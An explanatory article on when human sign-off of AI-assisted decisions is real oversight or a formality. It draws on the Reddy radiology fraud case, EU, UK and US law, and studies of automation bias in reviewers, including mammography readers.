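# Human sign-off on AI decisions: when a signature means real oversight and when it is a formality

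## What a human sign-off is and what it changes in law

A human sign-off is a named person's formal approval of an output before it takes effect. For example, a radiologist signs a report, a loan officer approves a refusal, or a military officer clears a target. Increasingly, software has drafted, ranked or recommended what the person approves. Such software is called a decision-support system because a human still formally decides. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a "human in the loop" is fast becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector policy, from the White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence to state bills.

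A signature looks the same whether or not anyone checked the decision. A sign-off is nominal when the signer checks so little that the outcome would almost always be the same without them. Accusations of nominal sign-off are older than the current wave of AI, and one well-documented accusation involved no AI.

### The Reddy case

Rajashakher Reddy, a radiologist, owned a firm in Atlanta that read scans remotely for hospitals without full-time radiologists. It sent out as many as 2,000 reports a day. Technicians drafted reports from the images but were not qualified to diagnose, so a radiologist was supposed to review each film and sign a report of his or her own conclusions. In July 2011 a federal jury convicted Reddy of wire fraud, mail fraud, health care fraud and obstruction of justice. He had signed more than 70,000 reports in eight months while opening images fewer than 5,900 times,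 according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Atlanta Radiologist Guilty of Fraudulently Passing Off Diagnoses Prepared by Non-Physician Employees* (2011). AuntMinnie's *Teleradiology firm exec headed to jail* uses the trade term for this practice, "ghosting". A judge sentenced Reddy to four and a half years in prison and ordered him to pay $919,000 in restitution, according to the department's *Atlanta Radiologist Sentenced to Prison* (2011).

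By signing, Reddy certified to the hospital that a radiologist had looked at the film and that the findings were his. According to prosecutors, the certification was false solely because Reddy signed technicians' drafts without looking at the films, or had staff sign with his password. They did not need to show that any finding was wrong, and they had no evidence that a patient had come to harm.

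Prosecutors used the firm's image archive as evidence because it logged users opening scans. Government agents counted 5,840 views by Reddy against 71,512 reports, or about one view for every twelve reports. Some reports went out under his name while he was on an overseas flight without internet access. Employees testified that he signed so fast that he seemed not to open the images. Prosecutors also accused him of ordering staff, after a subpoena arrived, to destroy the access records and fabricate new ones.

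In August 2013 a federal appeals court vacated all of Reddy's convictions and sent the case back for retrial. The opinion in *United States of America versus Rajashakher P. Reddy* (Voorhees, 2013) describes how unreliable the logs were. The archive recorded views through the firm's central server but not through servers at client hospitals, where Reddy said he had spent much of his time. Another of the firm's doctors, who had worked at one of those hospitals, had 64 logged views for roughly 7,077 reports. The firm's IT director called the logs "junk". The trial judge had also kept the jury from seeing a second radiologist's review, which agreed with 1,053 of the 1,060 reports sampled. The appeals court thought the government's circumstantial evidence was strong but held that the jury should have heard the defence's evidence too.

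That second radiologist mattered because technicians working alone would have made more mistakes, so if nearly all the reports were right, a radiologist had probably looked at the images. This inference holds only if a draft that no radiologist had checked would have been noticeably worse. If software that reads scans about as well as a doctor replaces the technicians, accurate reports are no longer evidence that a radiologist looked.

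### A check and a legal act

A sign-off is both a check, in which a person may catch an error before it does damage, and a legal act, whose effects can follow from the signature alone. A hospital that received a signed but unread report from Reddy's firm could treat the patient based on it and bill for it, just as it could with a careful one, at least until someone proved the signature was false.

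Across different fields of law the signature has four main effects:

- It can take a decision outside the rules on solely automated decisions, meaning decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that no human was meaningfully involved in. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, warn that people on the receiving end of decisions with some human involvement may lose data protection rights while learning very little about what the human did.
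- It makes the decision attributable to a person, who can then answer for it or take the blame for a system they barely controlled (a position that the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the "moral crumple zone").
- It certifies that something is true, as Reddy's signature certified that a radiologist had read the film.
- It meets a condition for payment, a licence or ownership. Reddy's firm billed the hospitals for interpretations by radiologists, and the hospitals in turn billed insurers and public programmes such as Medicare.

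Reading a scan or a loan file takes minutes, sometimes hours, while signing takes a second. An organisation that needs only the legal effect of a signature therefore always has a reason to get the signature without the check. How easily it can do so depends on how lawmakers have worded the requirement.

### The wording in Europe and Britain

Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to have software alone make a decision about them, whether or not it does so by profiling them, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain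 human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It sets no minimum amount of human work, so read literally, one click by a person would be enough to avoid it. Data protection authorities closed part of that gap in 2018 with guidance that requires the human involvement to be more than a token gesture and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap further in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

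*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), lists as a common mistake the belief that a decision is not automated if a human supervises it. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final choice between custody and rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the score. When staff rely that heavily on a recommendation, the EDPS advises the organisation using the system to presume that the system is deciding by itself. The paper disclaims any legal interpretation, so this is non-binding design advice.

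Britain put the threshold into statute with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act does not define "meaningful" further, but ministers can make regulations about what does and does not qualify.

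The same Act also made human involvement less important in law. A British organisation may now take many significant decisions without it, as long as the organisation informs the person and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits apply where the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records. This removes one motive for an empty signature on an ordinary loan refusal, because a lender can now automate the decision openly if it provides these safeguards, rather than facing a general restriction.

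Article 14 of the EU's AI Act starts from the other end. It applies to high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes many tools for hiring, credit scoring and policing. Their providers, the companies that develop them and put them on the market, must design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people assigned to the task must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
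- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong, or to miss what the machine missed;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

A separate article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For most systems, these rules don't require a person to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though some policing and border control uses are exempt.

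These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus amendment, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

People may not be able to do what Article 14 expects of them. Schwemer and Koivisto (2025), in *A Warm Body in the Loop*, argue that EU legislators have assumed overseers have almost superhuman abilities. They also point out that EU laws involve people at different stages. Under the AI Act, a person monitors the system as it runs, while the GDPR provides a right to human intervention when an automated decision has gone wrong. Under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, qualified staff are involved only at the complaint stage,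 so the first decision can be entirely automatic.

### The wording in the United States

American lawmakers have no common standard for human sign-off. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, tracked bills in state legislatures and Congress and found that some call for "review" and others for "meaningful review" or "affirmative review". Some forbid businesses from "solely relying" on AI, and others require that a human be the "final" decision-maker. These wordings place very different demands on the person signing off, as the following measures from Khan's August 2026 overview illustrate.

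| Measure | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Virginia HB 1642 (law, 2025) | Some "human involvement" in critical criminal justice decisions |
| Kentucky SB 4 (law, 2025) | Human review of public-sector decisions, depending on the risk or the use |
| Washington State health coverage law (2026) | A physician reviews any algorithmic decision that would deny a benefit |
| Right to Override Act (federal bill, 2025) | Health workers may override clinical software when they judge that better for the patient |
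| California SB 947 (bill, 2026) | An employer's reviewer compiles independent evidence about the worker before acting on a recommendation |
| Illinois SB 3702 (bill, 2026) | AI may not perform named nursing tasks, such as triage, at all |

Almost any human involvement would satisfy the Virginia wording, but an employer could not meet the California wording with a signature alone, because the reviewer has to produce something of their own. Some bills are weaker than any in the table. Under one type, any human review of a document, such as a healthcare document, releases the business from its duty to disclose that it used AI. Khan calls even a cursory review under such a bill an "escape clause". The signature then removes a protection, because the business no longer has to tell a patient that software wrote a letter once an employee has glanced at it.

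### How a required person can oversee nothing

A decision that cannot go ahead without a human's approval is not necessarily under human control. Baum and Laux (2026) explain why in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, which distinguishes two causal roles. A person has a constitutive role when the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution, and a corrective role when the process would finish without them but they can stop or change the result. Baum and Laux compare the constitutive role to a gate and the corrective role to a switch.

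The difference between a gate and a switch can be small in practice. The human is a gate if the software carries out its suggestion only after they approve it, and a switch if the software gives them thirty seconds to veto and otherwise proceeds. A mandatory sign-off is always a gate, even when it has become routine.

Baum and Laux associate oversight with the corrective role, but they also require the overseer to be prepared for the task and able to monitor the system and intervene, so that the risk from the AI falls substantially. Someone who must click "approve" on every case and does so without judgment is a gate by definition but provides no oversight. A supervisor who approves no individual cases but watches the system closely and can halt it may protect people better. This is also why the two sets of EU rules emphasize different things. Article 22 is most naturally read as requiring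 someone to be part of the decision, which a perfunctory gate can satisfy. Article 14 is about whether someone could effectively correct the system.

Two questions separate the signer's legal role from their role as a check on the AI: would the decision take effect without the signature, and would the signer stop a wrong output? In a nominal sign-off, the decision needs the signature to take effect, but the signer would let the error through and so has no influence on what is decided.

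One person can hold both roles, and in a small clinic or bank branch there may be nobody else to hold the second. Baum and Laux accept this but see a conflict, because someone whose job is to keep cases moving is part of the process that person is meant to view from a critical distance.

### The case against oversight rules, and for them

Rules that require human approval may do harm if that approval can be empty. Ben Green, a scholar of algorithms in government, argues this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which surveys 41 such policies. The evidence suggests that people are unable to perform the oversight these policies assign to them. By promising a safeguard that does not work, the policies lend legitimacy to flawed and controversial algorithms that agencies might otherwise have struggled to defend. When something goes wrong, the agency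 and the vendor can blame the human who was supposed to catch it. Green would shift the burden to institutions by requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm in the first place, and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before a democratic review approved the system.

According to Wilson and colleagues, the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role. A company would therefore have had good financial reason to describe its product as having a human in the loop and to leave the details vague.

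Green does not want to abandon human oversight, and there is a serious case for keeping the rules. Unions and professional associations have fought for them because the realistic alternative is often full automation with no added scrutiny. They argue that frontline workers have instincts that go beyond the data a system takes in. A nurse, for example, may notice something about a patient that never reached the record. A rule that gives the nurse the right to reject a recommendation protects that knowledge. Khan regards such provisions as hard-won but warns that businesses can make them meaningless in practice. A signature requirement also creates a duty that can be enforced. Prosecutors could charge Reddy with fraud only because hospitals were paying for a radiologist's reading. If the hospitals had agreed to buy technicians' drafts, a film that no radiologist had read would not have breached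 the agreement.

Green's second step depends on the first, because if reviewers caught most errors, the legitimacy that a sign-off lends would be deserved. Even if reviewers catch few errors, the argument is stronger against some rules than others. It is strongest against rules that trade another protection for the presence of a human, as Article 22 does on its literal reading and as the American disclosure exemptions do openly. It is weaker against Article 14, because the oversight required there does not excuse a provider from the AI Act's other duties for high-risk systems, such as testing and record-keeping. A nominal sign-off under such a rule wastes effort and may create false confidence, but the person affected keeps the other protections.

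### Five questions for any sign-off

It is therefore hard to tell from a rule's label what the human does. Five questions are more useful, and they apply equally to radiologists, claims reviewers, officers approving targets, content moderators and inventors.

1. What does the signer see? A technician's draft with the scan beside it allows a real check. The draft alone allows little more than proofreading.
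2. How long do they have? Reddy's 71,512 reports in eight months come to roughly 290 a day with no day off, or about two minutes each over a ten-hour day.
3. What does refusing cost them? It may be lost pay, a missed target, an argument with a manager, or blame if the machine turns out to have been right. An early version of a California bill on critical infrastructure, SB 1011, would have banned performance metrics that push workers into accepting a model's recommendations.
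4. What does the signature change in law? The more an organisation gains from the signature alone, the stronger its motive to collect it without the check.
5. How would an empty signature come to light? In Reddy's case the evidence came from access logs (whose wider use as a test raises problems of its own), flight times and the testimony of colleagues, after federal investigators had served a subpoena. The reports gave little away, since another radiologist agreed with almost every one he sampled.

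## Why reviewers approve wrong outputs

Prosecutors accused Reddy of signing reports without looking at the films. Reviewers who do look also approve wrong outputs, sometimes with the evidence against the output on the same screen. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies with 19,774 participants, describes two kinds of error that automation bias leads them into. An error of commission is acting on a wrong output without checking it against other information, as when an insurance reviewer approves a refusal that rests on a misread policy. An error of omission is failing to act because the system raised no alert, as when the software overlooks a forged invoice and the reviewer then overlooks it too.

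Reviewers seem to find a system's omissions harder to catch than its false alarms. Romeo and Conti describe experiments by Matzen and colleagues (2024) in which people looked for objects in images with the help of software. Participants noticed false alarms more easily than missed objects. A false alarm gives the reviewer a place to look, whereas a missed object could be anywhere in the image. Someone who signs off a list of findings may check every item and never search for what the list omits.

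### Catch rates by type of error

The number of wrong outputs a reviewer catches depends heavily on what the check requires. For *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues recruited 2,784 online workers in the United States and showed each one ten tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports. Each table came with a figure for one year and one category of emissions, presented as an AI's output, and the workers marked each figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control which ones were wrong and how, and modelled the errors on mistakes a language model had made with similar tables.

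| What was wrong with the figure | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|
| A garbled number, such as one with two digits confused | 82% |
| A real number from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| A number that broke the reporting rules | 31% |

Workers caught errors 82% of the time when they only had to match a number against a table. They caught rule errors only 31% of the time, because they had to understand what counts as a company's emissions, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Only 21% of workers correctly judged one accurate figure, which required knowing two ways of accounting for purchased electricity. Ben Green's claim that people cannot do the oversight that policies assign to them fits the results for rule errors much better than the results for table matching.

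Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so their experiment can't separate errors caused by the suggestions from those that hard tables would have caused anyway. A hiring experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, *No Thoughts Just AI*, did include this comparison. In it, 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations alongside a simulated AI that favoured candidates of particular races. Participants showed little bias when they chose without suggestions. When the AI was severely biased, they followed its picks around 90% of the time, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

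### Causes in the reviewer and causes in the job

Researchers and critics of human oversight point to five main causes: errors are too rare to hold reviewers' attention, reviewers see the machine's answer first, the volume of work tires them, they have no information of their own, and refusing takes more effort than approving. Only the influence of seeing the machine's answer first is strictly a reviewer bias. The other four are features of the job, although rare errors and high volume lead to mistakes because human attention is limited. Training might weaken a bias, but only the organisation that uses the system can shorten the queue or redesign the screen.

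Reviewers also differ in how much they already trust AI. A week before the emissions experiment, about 1,230 of its workers answered a survey on their attitudes to AI and automation. Those attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Workers with less favourable views of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures.

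**Rare errors.** If one output in 200 is wrong, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.5% of the time, and little in the daily work suggests that checking is worthwhile. Romeo and Conti describe a paradox that earlier reviewers of the research had noticed: users trust a more accurate system more, so they check it less and are more exposed when it fails.

A common illustration is a 2018 crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, after just under 20 minutes in autonomous mode. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argues that this was long enough for the operator to become complacent. The car alerted the operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. One crash cannot establish that the rarity of errors was the cause, and the operator was supervising a running system rather than approving outputs one by one. Laboratory evidence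 on rare errors is also thin, because a short experiment needs many errors to measure anything. In the emissions experiment, either four or seven of each worker's ten figures were wrong, an error rate no organisation would tolerate in software it relied on.

Reviewers can approve a wrong output because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Romeo and Conti report on two studies by Agudo and colleagues (2024), in which a total of 240 participants assessed whether defendants were guilty. Those who saw the AI's assessment before forming their own were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. The effect can appear even on very easy tasks. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified patterns of dark and light cells. Participants with a biased AI made mistakes on the one kind of pattern where its advice misled them, and almost none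 on the others.

In a small experiment with 40 people, Cao and colleagues (2023) found that participants relied more on the AI's answer when they had less time to decide after seeing it, and were readier to trust their own judgment when they had more time with the case beforehand. This suggests having reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's, but that order also has drawbacks. When Cabitza and colleagues (2023) tried both orders with radiologists and cardiologists, showing the AI's answer first improved diagnostic accuracy overall but misled doctors more when that answer was wrong. Doctors who judged first sometimes kept their initial view despite good advice, or became complacent once the AI had agreed with them.

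**Volume.** The evidence that fatigue itself makes reviewers approve wrong outputs is weaker than one might expect. Beck and colleagues caution that ten tables per worker may be too few to reveal it. Their workers spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest, but they may have sped up because of practice rather than fatigue. The evidence about load at any given moment is better. Romeo and Conti find that heavy workload, time pressure and complex tasks all increase reliance on wrong advice. People are also more likely to trust an output unduly when it is harder to verify.

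However, more time does not guarantee a better check. Workers in the emissions experiment spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds), and their correct and incorrect judgments took equally long. Workers who spent longer on the whole task caught somewhat more errors, once the researchers adjusted for other differences between workers, but they also rejected more correct figures.

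A reviewer who sees only what the AI saw, or only a summary of it, can judge whether an output is plausible but may have no way to tell that it is wrong. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists performed better when they received contextual information that the AI lacked, but that the AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average.

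Screen design can also discourage people from using information they do have. In a hiring experiment with 93 participants, Kupfer and colleagues (2023, reviewed by Romeo and Conti) gave some participants a single AI matching score for each candidate and others separate scores for education, skills and personality. Those given the single score checked less, although their decisions were no worse. Expertise also gives reviewers independent information. In a study of 210 nurses and physicians who assessed wounds (Kücking and colleagues, 2024), those trained in wound care were less likely to agree with a false recommendation.

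A second reviewer adds little if both people have seen the same suggestion first. Beck and colleagues warn that the two may agree because the suggestion influenced them both, which makes the work look better than it is.

**Extra work can discourage reviewers from rejecting outputs.** In the emissions experiment, half of the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. The first group flagged fewer figures, so they accepted more wrong ones but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics.

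Extra work thus discourages both justified and unjustified refusals. Whether it does harm depends on which mistake is worse. Wrongly rejecting a correct output may waste a few minutes, while missing an error in a benefits decision could deprive someone of their income. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people judge the outputs and another correct the rejected ones, so that rejecting an output creates no extra work for the person judging it. California's SB 947 bill would instead make approval laborious as well, by requiring independent evidence.

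### What an AI label changes

Reviewers sometimes miss an error even when they have the information to catch it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 working teachers in Greece to review a student's exercise that had already been given an incorrect mark of 5 out of 10. In the harsh version, the student had answered four of five items correctly and deserved 8. In the lenient version, the student had answered only one correctly and deserved 2. The teachers had a list showing which answers were correct, so they could work out the fair mark by counting. The researchers assigned the versions at random, and also chose at random whether to tell each teacher that a colleague or an AI had given the 5.

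The teachers moved towards the fair mark but usually stopped short of it. Leaving the 5 unchanged would have put them three points off. In the harsh version, they ended an average of 1.38 points from the fair mark if the 5 came from a colleague and 1.58 points if it came from an AI. After adjustment for differences between teachers, the AI label widened the gap by an estimated 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label. The average gaps were larger in the lenient version, at 1.93 points under the human label and 1.81 under the AI label, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

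The AI label therefore mattered when the error hurt the student. For lenient marks, the estimate is too imprecise to show whether the label had an effect, since it is compatible with the label reducing the gap by 0.63 points or increasing it by 0.41. However, a combined analysis found that the label's effect differed between the two versions.

The reason teachers deferred to a harsh AI is uncertain. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers' belief that the AI was competent and, to a lesser degree, that it was responsible for its decisions. But the teachers rated these qualities only after marking, so the ratings may partly be justifications for the marks they gave. The paper also reports that teachers thought human graders were more able than the AI in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

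The deference was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, although the differences between some of these groups and other teachers were uncertain. An organisation that picks its most enthusiastic AI users as reviewers could therefore get the people least likely to object. General scepticism did not reliably prevent deference either, since the teachers in the sample were, on average, slightly unwilling to let AI grade at all.

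### Whether explanations help

Software can explain an output, for instance by listing the factors that counted most or highlighting the part of an image it relied on. In principle, this gives a reviewer something to check. Romeo and Conti conclude that such explanations often make a system more acceptable to its users without making them better at spotting its errors. People may trust an output simply because it comes with an explanation.

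Simple and complex explanations have both failed to help reviewers catch wrong outputs. Jacobs and colleagues (2021) tested several types of explanation on 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants, and the simplest were the most misleading when the AI was wrong. In a personnel selection experiment with 1,403 participants, Cecil and colleagues (2024) found that complex explanations added to participants' mental load. Naiseh and colleagues (2023) tried four types of explanation with people screening chemotherapy prescriptions, and the variety did not help them recognise wrong recommendations.

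Explanations seem more useful when they make checking easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) gave 731 people mazes to solve with an AI's help, and explanations reduced overreliance when they were easy to use and the task was hard. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested ways to force people to think before accepting an AI's suggestion. They asked 199 participants to choose substitutes for ingredients in meals, and some had to wait for the suggestion, request it, or make their own choice first. These participants followed fewer wrong suggestions than those who only received an explanation, but they liked the system less. A company that chooses review software by asking its staff which version they prefer may therefore pick one that leads them to approve more errors.

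More recent reviews have found small gains from explanations. The meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026) found that people did better with explained AI advice than with no AI, but only slightly better than with AI advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias in their methods tended to report bigger gains. For the coloured maps used to explain AI decisions about images, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025) found that results depended strongly on the AI's accuracy and surprisingly little on the features of the explanation.

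Warning reviewers that an AI can make mistakes has some effect. Kupfer and colleagues found that such a warning made people check an AI's hiring recommendations more thoroughly. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, 93% of participants who had been warned later reported noticing errors, against 81.6% of the others, but the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI had been wrong. Recognising a particular mistake is also harder than knowing that the system makes them.

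### Rejecting outputs that are right

Some reviewers have the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to distrust or reject a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), cited by Beck and colleagues, found that people turned against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperformed humans. The emissions experiment showed little sign of this. Workers whose first three figures were all wrong treated later figures in much the same way as workers whose first three were all right.

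*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, provides the clearest evidence of aversion among professionals. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each compared 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose between them. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. A third of the professionals worked alone, a third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those with AI advice which kind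 they had and showed them how it weighted each characteristic.

Participants followed the AI only weakly. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following the advice every time. They were also no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, even though they knew which one they had.

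The AI's advice still changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they tended to favour women. With the fair AI, they no longer did. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women, and Italian applicants also lost out. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the participants as averse to algorithms rather than subject to automation bias. The participants gave up most of the benefit of the AI's predictions but still adopted some of its discriminatory bias.

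Participants in the American résumé experiment usually followed a severely biased AI, so the hiring context alone does not explain either tendency. The European professionals may have behaved differently because they had to state their own preferences before they saw any recommendations, which could have made them more willing to keep those preferences.

Reviewers can also favor advice that confirms what they already think. Romeo and Conti discuss three studies that found this preference but no general automation bias, including one of 124 police officers by Selten and colleagues (2023). In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, even though the two overlapped. A reviewer who often overrules an AI is therefore not necessarily catching its errors.

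### People with AI against either alone

Meta-analyses average these opposing tendencies. Across 1,955 results, *AutoAnalysis* (2026) finds that people working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized gain. For 171 results, the researchers could also compare the combination with AI alone. In those, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Results varied widely between experiments, so neither average predicts what will happen in a particular workplace.

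The same team's 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments suggests that adding a person helps when people are better than the AI at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in those cases, combinations beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, combinations did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. Losses appeared mainly in decision tasks, while people and AI tended to gain from creating content together. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. The larger 2026 analysis, however, found a loss again.

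As AI improves, more sign-offs will involve a system that is more accurate than the person signing. Many organisations would then get higher average accuracy without the reviewer. But average accuracy treats all errors alike, and a reviewer who introduces several harmless errors may still be worth keeping if they also stop one disastrous output. The signature may also be there to make someone answerable for the decision, which accuracy scores do not measure.

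### From the laboratory to the job

Most of these experiments involved people with little at stake, who worked for less than an hour with a system they would never use again. The results apply to a hospital or a bank only if training leaves the bias largely in place, and there is good evidence that it does. In a study that Romeo and Conti include, Bond and colleagues (2018) had 30 physicians read heart traces with automated diagnoses. Wrong diagnoses cut accuracy from about 85% to 42% among doctors specialising in cardiology, and from 86% to 27% among the others. Experienced radiologists reading mammograms also become less accurate when the AI misleads them. Romeo and Conti still regard professional experience as the most important protection, so error rates among online workers probably overstate those of specialists on the same task.

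Real consequences would also have to make little difference, and the evidence for that is much weaker. Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a bonus of £0.75, on top of a basic £1.95, for finishing among the most accurate 10%, and it did not improve their accuracy. Kupfer and colleagues found that stressing people's responsibility for the decision did not make them check more. But a small bonus or a reminder is not comparable to the threat of a lawsuit or the loss of a medical licence. Stakes can also push reviewers towards approval. Professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed after their experiment put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, so a reviewer whose employer dislikes refusals may have more to lose by correctly refusing an output than by approving it.

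Even capable reviewers could catch a smaller share of errors at work than in the experiments if those errors are rarer or harder to see. Every mark that the Greek teachers saw was wrong, and so were half of the single automated diagnoses in the heart-trace study. A system in daily use is likely to be wrong far less often, and its remaining errors may be the ones that are hardest to see.

Finally, professionals who use one system for months could learn where it fails, which is not possible in a single session. But they would need to find out which of their decisions were wrong, and participants interviewed by Gaudeul and colleagues complained that they had no such feedback. Some jobs provide very little of it. A bank, for example, seldom learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan.

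## Radiology: signing a report after the machine has read the scan

Researchers can test radiologists' sign-offs unusually well because the correct diagnosis often becomes clear later. A cancer that everyone overlooked on a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) may grow into a lump within a year or two. Researchers can collect old scans with known outcomes, show them to working radiologists, and count what they miss with and without AI.

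### From the scanner to the signed report

A technologist takes the images and the scanner sends them to an archive. A radiologist reviews them alongside the patient's history and any earlier scans, dictates the findings and signs the report. Hospitals add AI to this sequence in four ways. The software may mark suspicious areas before the radiologist looks, show its findings after the radiologist has formed an opinion, draft the report, or report some scans as normal without any radiologist reading them.

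A radiologist's signature has the same legal effects whatever the software contributed. It turns a draft into the final report, which enters the patient's record and guides other doctors' treatment. In the United States it also supports billing, because Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, pays a physician for interpreting a hospital scan only if a written report goes into the patient's record. Federal rules also require each mammography report to name the physician who interpreted the images. That physician needs a medical licence and must interpret at least 960 mammograms every two years to stay qualified, though any that the physician signed without reading would also count on paper.

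Medicare already has a rule against one kind of nominal sign-off. In teaching hospitals, trainees often draft the interpretation of a scan and a senior physician signs it. Medicare does not pay if the senior physician only countersigns. The physician must state that they personally reviewed the image and the trainee's interpretation, and that they agree with it or have edited it. If the senior physician's signature is the only one, Medicare assumes that they interpreted the scan themselves. Software does not sign reports, so Medicare makes the same assumption about a radiologist who approves an AI's draft without reading it.

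In a screening programme with salaried readers, such as Britain's, no fee depends on an individual signature. The important rule there is how many people must read each mammogram, which in Europe is usually two.

### When the AI marks the scan first

In the first arrangement, the radiologist sees the mammogram with suspicious areas outlined or with a suggested rating. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested the effect of wrong ratings. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for categorising breast findings, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82.3% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists,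 the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

The radiologists saw a suggestion with every one of these readings, so the experiment cannot show how many of the 12 misleading cases they would have got right alone. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham made that comparison in a study published in *Radiology* on July 14, 2026. According to a conference abstract of the work, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with a commercial AI product. The AI had missed cancers in 14 of the scans and wrongly marked the scans of 14 healthy women. It was right on the other 32.

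On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The typical reader went from finding ten of the 14 to finding five or six. In news coverage, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) called this a difference of 32 percent, while AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* called it 32 percentage points. Percentage points is correct, because the study's medians differ by 32 points, and the relative fall was 45%.

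The eye-tracking results show a much smaller effect in the same direction. On the cancers the AI had missed, readers' eyes came to rest 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 without it. Taib and colleagues interpret this as reduced search effort. In an earlier experiment with 12 radiologists, which Hall (2025) covers in *Mammography Study*, readers with AI looked longer at the areas that contained lesions but took no longer overall. Software that draws readers' eyes to what it marks could leave them less attention for everything else. Still, a 6% drop in the rate of fixations seems too small to explain a 45% drop in detections. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not outlined it.

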